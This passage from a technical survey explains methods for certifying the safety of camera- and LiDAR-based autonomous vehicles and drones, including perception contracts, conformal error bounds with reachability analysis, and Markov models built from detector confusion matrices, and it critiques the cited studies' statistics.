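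In the toy loop, suppose the error is at most 1.4 − w, where w is the brightness, from 0 in the dark to 1 in nominal light. The bound over the whole range is 1.4, and a car that starts within 0.6 of the centre can reach 1.0 and then 1.2, outside the lane. Splitting the initial offsets does not help, because even a centred car can reach 0.7 and then 1.05. Removing the darker half of the range lowers the bound to 0.9. The largest possible offset then rises from 0.6 to 0.75 and approaches 0.9, so the car stays in its lane and the computed domain is every brightness of at least 0.5. Any brightness above 0.4 would also have been safe, so the computed domain can be smaller than the true one.

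Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm always ends with either a domain or a counterexample if three conditions hold. The network must conform to its contracts, the system must meet or violate the requirement with some margin, and the contracts must shrink towards the network's actual estimates as the range of environments shrinks towards the nominal one. They tested the last condition with 80,000 samples from a runway-landing study. After three and six rounds of narrowing, each contract lay inside the previous one and still contained the estimate for the nominal environment.

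### A runway landing and a drone race

The landing study concerns a prototype that steers an aircraft to the runway by camera. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric algorithm works out the aircraft's position and orientation from their locations in the image. The state has six variables: three for position, plus yaw, pitch and speed. The approach begins 2.3 kilometres out at a height of 120 metres. The aircraft must stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes or abort the landing. Li and colleagues varied the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, with 1.0 as the nominal value, and the angle of a simulated sun from about −6 to 34 degrees relative to the runway.

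The domain the algorithm found has an irregular shape. Perception was mostly poor when the ambient light was below 0.6 or above 1.15. It was also poor in nearly nominal light when the sun angle was roughly 14 to 23 degrees, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. At the same sun angles but in much dimmer ambient light, between 0.4 and 0.6, the system worked because the sun made up for the missing light. An expert who specified one range for brightness and another for sun angle would have to include the conditions with glare or exclude the dim but safe combinations.

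In the second study, a drone with 12 state variables flies through a series of gates. The simulator renders images from a neural radiance field, a scene model learned from photographs. The drone's perception program combines the current image with earlier ones, so its accuracy depends on the path flown. Li and colleagues therefore sampled along the planned path. The resulting domain is a roughly ball-shaped region around clear, bright conditions.

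| | Runway landing | Drone gates |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, sun angle | Ambient light, fog |
| Rounds of narrowing | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance demanded | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance on the contract's own samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance in simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Unsafe flights inside the domain | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights outside the domain | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

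The algorithm can also report failure. When Li and colleagues widened the range of initial positions for the landing, for instance from heights of 118–122 metres to 100–140 metres, it returned a counterexample, a set of states and conditions from which all 30 simulated landings violated the requirement.

These results support using the method to find dangerous conditions more than they support its safety proof. In the simulated landings inside the domain, about 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, or roughly 14 per landing, and the theorem does not cover a landing with even one such estimate. One of the 30 landings left the computed reachable sets, though it stayed within the safety requirement. The direct evidence of safety is therefore the 30 landings themselves, which are compatible with a failure rate as high as nearly 10% at 95% confidence.

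The conformance figures have a smaller problem. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to choose the number of samples, about 34,500 for the landing, needed to state 90% conformance with 99.9% confidence. But the inequality applies to a contract fixed before the test samples are drawn, and here the same samples determine the contract. The separate simulated flights are better evidence, and they gave higher figures in both studies.

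### Lyapunov perception contracts

A landing system should keep the aircraft within set bounds and also return it to its path if a gust pushes it off. Control engineers prove this kind of property with a Lyapunov function V, which gives every state a nonnegative number and decreases along every motion of the system until the system reaches a target set. V behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which falls until the pendulum hangs still.

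Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, build a contract around such a function. The contract M is a set-valued observer, meaning that it gives a set of possible estimates for each state where a network gives one. Let the target set contain exactly the states where V is at most some number c. Conformance means the same as before, but correctness now requires V to decrease for every state x outside the target set and every estimate x̂ in M(x):

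∇V(x) · f(x, g(x̂)) ≤ −W(x).

Time is continuous here, so f is the state's rate of change, and the left-hand side is the resulting rate of change of V. W is a continuous function that is zero on the target set and positive everywhere else. V decreases for every estimate that the contract permits, including the network's actual estimate, so the system converges to the target set.

The toy loop moves in steps, but the same idea applies with V = |y|. If errors never exceed b, the size of the next offset is at most 0.5|y| + 0.5b, which is smaller than |y| whenever |y| > b. The target set is therefore |y| ≤ b. With b = 0.2, a car starting anywhere in the lane moves towards the region within 0.2 of the centre, the same limit that the reachable sets approached.

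Lyapunov contracts generalise the invariant version because a system whose V decreases everywhere outside the target set can never leave that set or any larger set of the form "V is at most d". Each of these sets is an invariant, so an engineer who only needs an invariant can choose that invariant as the target. Choosing a smaller target adds the requirement that the system return to it.

The target set also removes the difficulty Hsieh and colleagues had at the centre of the lane, because V does not have to decrease further once the car is inside the set.

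DaReLPC, the algorithm for finding these contracts, learns the centre and radius from data as before. It then divides the states into a fine grid and uses CROWN, a tool that bounds a function over a whole region, to find the largest possible rate of change of V in each cell. If V might fail to decrease in some cell outside the target set, the algorithm narrows the conditions and learns a new contract.

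Li and colleagues applied it to a version of the landing system in which the camera supplies only the position and gyroscopes measure the orientation. V is half the squared distance from the planned path, plus a term that grows with the error in orientation. They set c to 6.48, which is half of 3.6 squared, so an aircraft in the target set is within 3.6 metres of its path.

The study used two sets of images. The first came from a simulator, with the same ranges of ambient light and sun angle as in 2023. The second came from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with ambient light from 0.6 to 1 and a snow level from 0 to 0.4. The algorithm found a contract and an operating design domain for each set. Again the domains were not simple ranges, and an unsafe combination of conditions could lie between two safe ones. The Google Earth images show real airports, but the researchers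 still adjust the light and snow in them.

### From the estimate back to the true state

All these contracts map a true state to permitted estimates, and a machine in operation needs the reverse. The preimage of an estimate is the set of all states for which the contract permits that estimate:

M⁻¹(x̂) = {x : x̂ is in M(x)}.

If the network conforms, the true state is always in this set.

However, a contract that permits every estimate the controller can tolerate has an uninformative preimage. In the toy loop, M(y) runs from 2y − 2 to 2y + 2, so the preimage of an estimate of 0 runs from −1 to 1, which is the whole lane. It rules out no position because the controller does nothing when the estimate is 0, and doing nothing is safe anywhere in the lane. A useful preimage needs a bound on the errors the network actually makes. If those errors never exceed 0.3, the car is between 0.2 and 0.8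 when the estimate is 0.5.

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learn such a set directly from data. Their inverse perception contract is a small neural network that takes the machine's state and an estimate of an outside quantity, and outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the quantity's true value. They tested it on a quadcopter that has to find a landing pad with its camera. A motion-capture system supplies the quadcopter's position, and only the pad's position is uncertain. Most of the error arises because the camera and the motion-capture system are not synchronised, so the image lags behind the measured position.

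The ellipsoid consists of all points p with |C(p − c)| ≤ 1, where c is its centre and the matrix C sets its shape. The network outputs the three coordinates of c and the nine entries of C. For a training example with true pad position z, let q = |C(z − c)|, which is at most 1 exactly when the ellipsoid contains z. Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

- max(0, 1 + (q − 1)/α), averaged over the examples, which is large when the true position lies outside the ellipsoid and still positive when it lies only just inside. The constant α sets how deep inside counts as enough.
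- −λ log det(CᵀC), also averaged, which grows with the ellipsoid's volume. Without it, the network could avoid all errors by drawing an ellipsoid around the entire room.

Sun and colleagues prove a bound on how often the true value lies outside the ellipsoid. For N independent training examples, and with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2Nε²), this error rate is at most

(average training penalty) + (12L/α)√(m/N) + ε.

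The average uses the first penalty, capped at 1 for each example. Here m is the number of network parameters, and L measures how much q can change when the parameters change.

The bound holds for any distribution of the data, but at the scale of this experiment it is probably too loose to guarantee anything. The network has 64 × 128 = 8,192 weights between its two hidden layers alone, and the training set had 5,000 examples. The square root is therefore above 1.2, and the bound exceeds 100% unless L is less than about a fifteenth of α.

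The better evidence comes from flights. In a new test flight under manual control, the ellipsoid missed the pad's true position in 0.19% of measurements. Sun and colleagues report about 300 measurements for this flight, but a single miss in 300 would be 0.33%, so one of the two numbers must be inaccurate. They then placed the pad at ten random locations. To land safely, the quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 high at the pad. It landed only when the ellipsoid was small enough to fit inside a box of that size, and otherwise flew closer and measured again. All ten landings succeeded. A baseline that followed the same procedure but always drew a tiny ellipsoid around the estimate failed in nine out of ten attempts.

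The baseline accepted its first measurement every time, so the improvement came from recognising poor measurements and taking another. Nothing guarantees that the next measurement will be better, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure might never result in a landing.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

A car in traffic can't always wait for a better measurement, so Miao and colleagues' correction method picks one state from the preimage and controls the car as if that state were the true one. They posted the preprint in September 2026, but an anonymised version with the same experiments was online by 2024.

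The method picks the riskiest state in the preimage that also lies in the invariant. Suppose the camera-based estimate places a stopped vehicle 45 metres ahead and the preimage runs from 38 to 50 metres. The car from the earlier braking example needs 40 metres to stop. It would keep driving if it used the estimate alone, but the corrected controller acts as if the distance were 38 metres and brakes.

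This is safe if the risk measure orders states so that any action that keeps a riskier state in the invariant also keeps a less risky one in it. By conformance, the true state is in the preimage, so it is at most as risky as the chosen state. The controller is safe under perfect perception, so its action for the chosen state keeps that state in the invariant. The same action therefore keeps the true state in the invariant, which proves the theorem.

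The proof does not use the correctness condition of a perception contract. A network that conforms to a correct contract is already safe and needs no correction, so the method is useful when the network's errors stay within known sets that are too large for the original controller to keep the system safe.

The condition on risk is plausible for braking, since a car that brakes hard enough for an obstacle at 38 metres also brakes hard enough for one at 50. It can fail for steering. In the toy loop, let risk be the distance from the centre, and suppose the preimage contains both 0.9 and −0.8. The method picks 0.9 and moves the car by −0.45. If the true offset is −0.8, the car ends up at −1.25, outside the lane. The method is safe for steering only if the preimage is narrow enough to determine which way to steer.

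In the experiments, the risk was the largest of three weighted terms, which grow as the heading, the lane offset and the distance to the vehicle ahead approach their unsafe limits. Miao and colleagues chose the weights by trial and error to meet the condition. They also learned the preimage from data with a Bayesian neural network instead of inverting a contract. The network's weights are random variables, so it gives a different output each time it processes the same estimate, and the collected outputs serve as the preimage.

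They tested 54 simulated scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six weather settings and three steering methods. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine clear-weather scenarios were safe with the networks' own estimates. The other 45 are the failures described earlier, and the correction made 33 of them safe. The corrected drives took 2.8% longer on average than drives with perfect perception, so the car did not stay safe by crawling or stopping.

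The correction's success depended strongly on the steering method. Out of 15 bad-weather scenarios per method, it made all 15 safe with a simple geometric controller, 12 with a version of the Stanley controller, and only 6 with a version of Pure Pursuit. The 12 remaining failures all involved contract violations. The networks, roads and weather were the same for all three methods, so the choice of controller must have affected either how often violations occurred or how much harm they did.

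### Which conditions the samples represent

All of these methods start from a list of conditions that someone chose. The landing and drone studies each varied two parameters at a time, and Miao and colleagues expect experts to name the most important factors. The computed domain does not classify conditions outside the list, such as reflections from a wet runway, as safe or unsafe. The two refinement algorithms also rely on the system working in the nominal environment. If it does not, narrowing the range may never lead to a proof.

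Within the list, conformance is an average over the samples, so a contract with 90% conformance can fail completely in a condition that makes up a tenth of the samples. If the samples are spread evenly over brightness but an operator flies mostly at dusk, conformance on that operator's flights could be far lower. Li and colleagues write in the 2023 paper that their results make sense only if the sampling distribution stays the same in deployment.

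Sun and colleagues trained an inverse contract with a camera buffer of one image, then enlarged the buffer so that the images lagged further behind. The rate at which the ellipsoid missed the pad rose from 0.19% to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and finally 11.05% with a buffer of five. None of the contract's inputs indicated the extra lag.

Miao and colleagues collected 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates in three hours of simulated driving, across 20 weather settings and three kinds of road. A safe controller did all the driving, so the data may contain few of the dangerous positions where a correction matters most. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), by contrast, pairs the safety proof with a separate validation step in the environment where the system will operate, to test whether the data match that environment.

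## Measured error bounds fed into reachability analysis

A perception contract starts from an invariant, but no invariant is known for many controllers, for example when the controller is itself a neural network or the machine only has to complete one manoeuvre, such as turning a corner. A second group of methods starts from the perception network's measured errors. Engineers record complete runs of the machine, use split conformal prediction to compute an error bound from them, and enter the bound into a reachability tool as they would an ordinary sensor's error margin.

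Working in this order requires only the controller, a model of the dynamics, and recorded runs with known true states. Engineers choose the failure probability, and it can apply to a complete run, unlike the precision figures in the contract studies. The remaining calculation is ordinary worst-case reachability, and tools for it already accept neural-network controllers. Lindemann and colleagues also argue that conformal prediction scales to complex systems and that newcomers to the field can understand and extend it.

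The drawback is that a bound on error size doesn't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. In the toy loop, the neighbouring-lane error of 2 is harmless when the car is centred. But if the measured bound is 2, the analysis must also allow that error at the edge of the lane, where it takes the car to 1.5.

In an earlier paper, *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) bounded the error by assuming smoothness, meaning that the error grows only at a limited rate as the state moves away from a training example. For machines with known linear dynamics, they designed a controller that keeps the state close enough to the training data for the bound to hold.

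### A bound of 0.4 in the toy loop

Suppose calibration gives an error bound of 0.4 and the car may start anywhere in its lane. Each step changes the largest possible offset from r to 0.5r + 0.2, so it falls from 1 to 0.7, then 0.55, then 0.475. After k steps it is 0.4 + 0.6/2ᵏ, which approaches 0.4. The car therefore stays in its lane as long as its errors stay within the bound.

If 0.4 is a 95% bound for a single image, the errors may not stay within it for long. If errors are independent, the probability that 20 in a row stay within the bound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Errors in successive images are rarely independent, so we have to use the union bound, under which the probability that at least one error exceeds 0.4 is at most the sum of the probabilities for each image. That sum is 20 × 5% = 100%, so the union bound provides no guarantee over 20 images.

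### One score for a whole run

Dividing the failure probability among the steps restores the guarantee. For a 95% guarantee over 20 steps, each step gets a bound that fails with probability 0.25%, and these probabilities sum to 5%. But a bound that fails so rarely has to be large and needs a lot of data. Under the sample-size rule for conformal bounds, 20 steps require at least 399 calibration runs before any finite bound exists, and 90 steps require 1,799.

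The union bound is much more conservative than necessary because it counts a run once for every step at which the run breaks its error bounds. It is exact only if no run breaks its bounds at more than one step. Real errors cluster, so a run with bad glare has bad estimates for many steps in a row.

The alternative is to give each run a single score. Whole runs are exchangeable if they start independently under the same conditions, even though successive images within a run are not. The simplest score is the largest error in the run. With 99 calibration runs, there is a 95% probability that the error stays within the 95th smallest score throughout a new run, however many steps it has. Because the same bound applies to every step, it is looser than necessary for the early steps if errors grow over time.

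Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, fix this by weighting the steps. The score of a run with errors e₁ to e_T is

R = max(w₁|e₁|, …, w_T|e_T|),

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. If C is the conformal bound on R, the error at step t is at most C/w_t, for all steps at once.

If the errors in a two-step run reach 0.1 at the first step and 0.4 at the second, equal weights of 0.5 give C = 0.2 and a bound of 0.4 at both steps. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give C = 0.08 and bounds of 0.1 and 0.4, which match the errors exactly.

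An optimisation program finds the weights that minimise C on one set of calibration runs, and the final C is calculated from a second set. Using the same runs for both would break exchangeability, because the weights would fit those runs better than a new run.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested this on networks that forecast motion, so the errors were in prediction rather than perception. Both tests used a 95% coverage target and 100 random splits of the data. For pedestrians' positions over 20 steps, average coverage was 95.6% with the weighted score and 99.5% with the union bound. For an F-16's altitude over 25 steps, it was 95.3% and 99.3%. Coverage far above the target means the bounds are larger than they need to be. The weighted score helped more with the pedestrians because their errors had a longer tail, which makes the union bound's stricter per-step probability enlarge the bound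 more.

### Bounds that depend on the state

Time weights work well only if all runs reach the difficult places at about the same time. Perception errors usually depend more on where the machine is and what it is doing than on the time step. Camera images blur at high speed, and reflections at particular angles cause errors in LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. If some cars reach a patch of glare at step 30 and others at step 50, a time-based bound has to be large for all the steps in between.

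Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, therefore attach the bound to the state. They published the method in February 2025, and Geng and colleagues extended it that December. They assume known dynamics, a fixed controller, and independent calibration runs driven by that same controller. A bound for a total failure probability a comes from three steps:

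1. Divide the state space into M regions, and divide a into shares a₁, …, a_M that add up to a.
2. For each calibration run and each region it enters, record the largest error that the network makes while the machine is in that region. If a run leaves the region and returns, all its visits count together.
3. For each region i, use these largest errors as nonconformity scores and compute the conformal bound bᵢ with failure probability aᵢ.

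The February version gives every region the same share, a/M, while the December version allows the shares to differ. Assigning a bigger share to a region with a few very large errors lowers its bound considerably, and reducing the share of a region with uniformly small errors barely raises its bound.

The combined guarantee follows from the union bound. Let Eᵢ be the event that, at some step of a new run, the machine is in region i and the error exceeds bᵢ. By step 3, Eᵢ has probability at most aᵢ. (Eᵢ cannot occur in a run that never enters region i.) If the error ever exceeds the bound for the machine's current region, at least one Eᵢ has occurred, and the probability of that is at most a₁ + … + a_M = a.

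This is the same union bound as before, but over regions instead of time steps. If the 5% failure probability is split equally among seven regions, each regional bound may fail with probability 0.71% and needs at least 139 runs through the region. A separate bound for each of 90 time steps needed 1,799 runs.

The reachability analysis adds no further probability of failure. At every state, the reachability tool allows for any error up to that region's bound, so if every error in a run stays within its bound, each state of the run lies in the corresponding set. The probability that at least one error in the run exceeds its bound is at most a, so the whole run stays inside the sets with probability at least 1 − a. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the run is safe with at least that probability.

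In the toy loop, suppose the bound is 0.1 within 0.5 of the centre and 0.4 elsewhere. The largest possible offset falls from 1 to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, as before, because the car might still be in the outer region. Once it is below 0.5, only the inner bound applies, so it falls to about 0.29 and then 0.19, and approaches 0.1 instead of 0.4.

These sets are weaker than strict reachable sets, which contain every possible state, because the remaining 5% of runs can end up anywhere. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the general point that a conformal set can have exactly its stated coverage and still be far from the full reachable set.

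### Choosing regions and merging branches

The method depends heavily on where the region boundaries are. In the February study, five regions of equal width gave a reachable set with a maximum width of 0.520, while five regions chosen by a search algorithm reduced this to 0.163.

Each candidate division would ideally go through the reachability tool, but one such analysis can take more than a hundred hours of computing. The search minimises a cheaper quantity instead:

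loss = Σᵢ Σ γᵗ nᵢ bᵢ.

The inner sum covers the nᵢ data points in region i, and t is the time step of each point. The number γ is slightly below 1 (0.9 in the first study), so early steps count more. Both weightings reflect how reachable sets grow, since a loose bound enlarges them more in a region that the machine visits often, and an error margin added early carries through all later steps.

The regions are boxes, defined by cuts along each state variable. A genetic algorithm starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts and gives the regions in each set equal shares of a. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the better half and refills the population by mixing pairs of survivors and randomly changing their cuts and shares. It also adjusts the shares so that they add up to a and every region has enough data for a finite bound. The runs used in this search are not used to compute the final bounds.

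Some boxes contain no data, but the reachable sets may extend into them. Geng and colleagues merge each empty box with the neighbouring region that has the lowest bound. The guarantee still holds if the regions are fixed before calibration, because it concerns typical runs, which rarely enter these boxes. But nobody has measured the network's errors there, so the low bound would be unreliable if a change to the machine made it enter one.

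Regions also slow the reachability analysis. When a reachable set crosses a boundary between regions, the tool has to track the part on each side separately, with its own error bound. These parts can split again at later steps, so their number can grow exponentially.

The tool, Verisig, represents each branch as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the approximation error. Waite and colleagues deleted any branch that lay entirely inside another. With seven regions, this cut the average time from 11,605 to 5,249 seconds without changing the size of the largest set.

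Geng and colleagues also limit the number of branches per step. When there are more branches than the limit allows, a clustering algorithm groups those whose centres are close together. The tool replaces each group with one Taylor model, built around the group's average, with an interval wide enough to cover every member. The merged sets still include every reachable state, so the safety proof remains valid, but they also contain extra states.

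### Mountain Car

Mountain Car is a standard test problem in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first roll up the opposite slope to gain speed. In both versions of the study, a neural network estimates the car's position from a greyscale image, and a second network chooses the thrust. The controller receives the true speed, so only the position is uncertain.

The researchers simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps each, using half for calibration and half for testing, with a target coverage of 95%. For the region-based method, they used 500 of the calibration runs to choose the regions and the other 1,500 to compute the bounds. They compared this method with the time-weighted score of Cleaveland and colleagues. In the table, total size is the sum of the widths of the reachable sets over all steps, and coverage is the fraction of test runs in which every error stayed within its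 bound.

| Method | Total size | Largest set | Hours | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions, unequal shares | 9.496 | 0.434 | 96.4 | 95.2% |
| 3 regions, unequal shares | 6.016 | 0.202 | 99.5 | 96.1% |
| 4 regions, unequal shares | 5.254 | 0.166 | 110.6 | 95.2% |
| 7 regions, unequal shares | 4.362 | 0.114 | 282.7 | 94.8% |
| 7 regions, equal shares | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256.0 | 95.2% |
| Time weights, best result | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48.4 | 94.2% |

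With seven regions, the total size was 4.36, about 21% below the best time-weighted result of 5.51. The analysis took 256 hours instead of 48. These hours are probably totals over 200 pieces that ran in parallel, since the February paper gives a similar time per piece. With two or three regions, the method did worse than time weights. Unequal shares helped a little for most numbers of regions, but not for seven.

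The coverage figures of 95.2% and 94.2% are too close to show that either method is better. Testing on only 2,000 runs can shift such a figure by about half a percentage point up or down by chance, and the random choice of calibration runs adds a similar amount of variation.

The sizes also cover only a fifth of the starting range. Calibration runs started anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45, but the February paper gives sizes for starts between −0.51 and −0.49, and the December analysis used 200 intervals of width 0.0001, which add up to the same width. This is a fair basis for comparing the methods, but the safety guarantee for those starts is weaker than 95%, because the 5% failure rate is an average over the whole range. If all the failures fell in that fifth, a quarter of the runs starting there would break their bounds.

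Geng and colleagues present the study as a test under distribution shift, and the shift is between training and calibration. They trained the position network on sharp images with varying contrast, then blurred the images in all 4,000 simulated runs, in both the calibration half and the test half. The network's errors became large in some positions and stayed small in others. Conformal prediction allows this shift as long as new runs resemble the calibration runs. The study shows that engineers can get a valid bound for a network working outside its training conditions if they recalibrate in the new conditions. It does not test blur that first appears after calibration.

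### A racing car at a corner

In the second case study, which appears only in the December paper, a one-tenth-scale model racing car has to turn a corner between two corridors. A network takes 21 LiDAR distances and estimates the car's distance from its planned path and its heading error. A particle filter, which tracks many simulated copies of the car and keeps those that match the readings, then improves the estimates. The controller always steers 15 degrees left or right, depending on the sign of the combined error.

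The experiment again used 4,000 runs, this time of 50 steps, or five seconds. The search placed cuts in both horizontal directions, and most of the large errors were near the corner. The best result had nine regions and a total reachable area of 2.456 square metres, about half a percent smaller than the 2.469 for the best time-weighted bounds. The verified distance to the nearest wall improved from 19.8 to 20.95 centimetres. Computing time was similar, at 212.5 and 195.5 hours.

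The advantage seen in Mountain Car almost disappeared. One likely reason is that all the cars start close together with the same throttle and reach the corner at nearly the same time, so time is a good substitute for position. The union bound over nine regions also wastes part of the error budget. Coverage on the test runs was 97.5%, well above the target, compared with 94.6% for the time-weighted bounds. Geng and colleagues suggest replacing the union bound with an optimised score across regions, which could make the sets smaller.

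Most branches here came from the controller, not from the region boundaries. Whenever the reachable set includes both signs of the error, the tool has to follow a left turn and a right turn. The limit on branches therefore had a large effect:

| Maximum branches | Hours (rounded) | Distance to wall (cm) | Area (m², rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49 | 8.99 | 3.89 |
| 50 | 74 | 19.92 | 3.06 |
| 100 | 109 | 20.95 | 2.61 |
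| 300 | 213 | 20.95 | 2.46 |
| 500 | 336 | 20.95 | 2.45 |

Using more than 100 branches reduces the area but not the risk, because the car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, before the branches have multiplied and before most of the merging happens. An engineer who only wants to know whether the car can hit a wall could stop at 100 and save half the time.

### Why not just count the safe runs?

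One objection to both studies is that the researchers could have counted the unsafe runs, since they had thousands of complete runs with the final controller and known true states. If none of 2,000 test runs hits a wall, the probability of hitting one is below 0.15% at 95% confidence. That is a much stronger statement than "safe with probability at least 95%", and it requires no reachability analysis.

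Waite and colleagues argue that sets computed by statistics alone would be larger, because such methods ignore what is known about the dynamics. They also list uses for the sets beyond a single safety verdict, including monitoring a machine in operation and planning around other vehicles, where the size of the sets matters. But counting takes less work and gives a stronger answer when the only question is whether this controller is safe from these starting positions.

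The analysis is more valuable if the error bound holds beyond the runs it was measured on. A new controller makes the recorded paths obsolete, but the network's errors at each position might stay roughly the same, in which case the tool could compute new reachable sets from the old bounds. Neither study tests this, and the proof covers only runs driven by the controller that collected the data. The best evidence that error bounds stay usable longer than recorded paths comes from work on machines with unknown dynamics.

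### When the dynamics are learned

All the reachability calculations so far used a known formula for the next state. If engineers have to learn that formula from data, the learned model has errors too, and conformal prediction can bound them in the same way.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, fit a linear model to recorded runs. For each calibration run, they start the model at the true initial state, apply the recorded control inputs, and compare its predictions with what happened. They divide the error at each step by the typical error at that step, and the largest result is the run's score. This scaling serves a similar purpose to the time weights but needs no optimisation program. They then compute the model's reachable sets and enlarge them by the calibrated error. Guaranteeing 95% coverage, with 95% confidence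 over the random draw of the calibration set, requires at least 59 calibration runs, whatever the number of steps.

They then changed the initial states and the controller. Average coverage stayed above 99%, while sets calibrated directly on the recorded states lost coverage. The model accounts for the new initial states and inputs, so only its own error has to stay similar. This supports calibrating on the model's errors rather than on recorded states, but it applies only partly to cameras. A camera's errors can depend strongly on position, and a new controller may take the machine to positions where they are larger.

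*Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) applies the same enlargement to a Koopman model, which represents the state as a longer list of numbers that change almost linearly.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, February 2026) combines conformal bounds with training. The method learns a neural-network model of the dynamics and a controller together, and it rewards controllers whose safety is easier to verify. It bounds the distance between the true state after t steps and the state the model predicts after running for t steps from a known start. Because this distance measures the accumulated error directly, the method does not have to carry a one-step bound forward as the toy loop does.

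Each predicted state has a set of possible true states around it, and the remaining task is to check that none of these sets contains an unsafe state. For nonlinear safety limits, Ma and colleagues name (α,β)-CROWN, a verifier that can prove properties of a neural network's output. If the limits apply to each state variable separately, as when a cart must stay on its track and its pole must stay near upright, checking one variable at a time is enough.

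This check covers one start at a time, so they repeat it for N random starts. If a fraction p of them pass, the probability of a safe run is at least

(p − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) (1 − a)(1 − δ),

where a is the failure probability of the conformal bound and δ allows for an unlucky sample of starts. With their values (N = 2,000, a = 10% and δ = 5%), the guarantee cannot exceed 83% even if every start passes.

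They tested seven control tasks. In the pole-balancing task, their controller kept a high verified probability of safety for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the five comparison methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Time weights and the union bound, the two ways of covering a whole run, gave almost the same result in most tasks, and the union bound did better in one drone task. The prediction errors in these systems changed little over time, so the weights offered little advantage.

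The theorem behind the formula assumes that the conformal bound holds with probability 1 − a for every start. Split conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starts, so the probability could be much lower for some of them. The average guarantee is still enough to prove a slightly weaker result. If a fraction p of all starts pass the check and a run breaks its bounds with probability at most a, then a run both passes the check and stays within its bounds with probability at least p − a, instead of the theorem's p(1 − a). With a = 10%, this lowers the guarantee from 87.3% to 87% for p = 97%, and from 45% to 40% for p = 50%.

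The controller in these experiments always receives the true state, which is a larger restriction. Ma and colleagues call this the most important open problem for their method. A machine that estimates its state from a camera and also learns its dynamics would need a bound on the perception error too. The two errors would affect each other, because a wrong state estimate changes the action, which changes the states where the learned model has to be accurate.

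## Detector error rates inside probabilistic model checking

A bound on error size is little help when the detector's output is a single bit, as in emergency braking, because a miss has no size. A worst-case analysis must either assume that the detector never misses, which is true of no real detector, or allow a miss in every image, in which case the car never detects the obstacle and hits it.

A single miss is often harmless. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker, the software that follows objects from one image to the next, loses the vehicle only after nine misses in a row, and it takes five more to cause a crash. Safety therefore depends on how likely misses are to accumulate into an accident. But engineers measure a detector one image at a time, so *The missing link* (2021) argues that a safety case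 needs an explicit formula linking the error rate for single images to the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors. The formula may have to change with the weather, because rain can spoil many images in a row.

In probabilistic model checking, the engineer supplies a finite list of states and the probability of each move between them, and a program such as PRISM or Storm calculates the probability that a run ever reaches an unsafe state.

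### Three misses in a row

Suppose a car gets three images of an obstacle before it is too late to brake. One detection is enough to stop the car, and the detector misses the obstacle in 5% of images. After each image, the car starts braking with probability 0.95 or continues with probability 0.05. This is a Markov model, meaning that the probabilities of the next move depend only on the current state. The car crashes if the detector misses all three times, which has probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000 approaches.

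Multiplying the three rates assumes that the misses are independent. If the obstacle is a black car at dusk, a detector that misses it in the first image will probably also miss it in the second. In the extreme case, the detector misses the obstacle in all three images or in none, and the probability of a crash is 0.05. It can't be higher, because three misses in a row include a miss in the first image. A measured miss rate of 5% is therefore compatible with both one crash in 8,000 approaches and one in 20.

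### From a confusion matrix to a Markov model

For a real machine, the construction has four steps:

1. Divide the true states into a finite number of bins, such as 5-metre ranges of distance to the obstacle.
2. Run the detector on labelled images from each bin and count how often it returns each label. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix. Dividing each row by its total gives the estimated probability of each label in that bin.
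3. For each bin and label, use the controller and the dynamics to work out which bins the machine can reach next.
4. Combine the two, so that the machine makes the moves for a given label with the estimated probability of that label.

The model's size depends on the number of bins and labels, not on the size of the network. Mitra and colleagues also describe a tool, PACTI, that works backward from a minimum probability of safety to derive requirements on the confusion matrix.

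Step 3 often gives several possible next bins, because cars at opposite ends of one bin can end up in different places. Engineers usually have no probabilities for these alternatives, so the model leaves them open. The result is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ when action a occurs. For each s and a, these probabilities add up to 1. The actions here stand for whatever the model leaves open, although in other fields they are usually somebody's decisions. The model checker finds the lowest probability of safety over all ways of choosing the actions.

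### The taxiing study

The 2023 case study *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* applied the construction to TaxiNet, the network in an experimental Boeing system for the taxiing task described earlier, with five bands of position and three of heading. The heading results were uneven:

| True heading | Estimate: left | Estimate: straight | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
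| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

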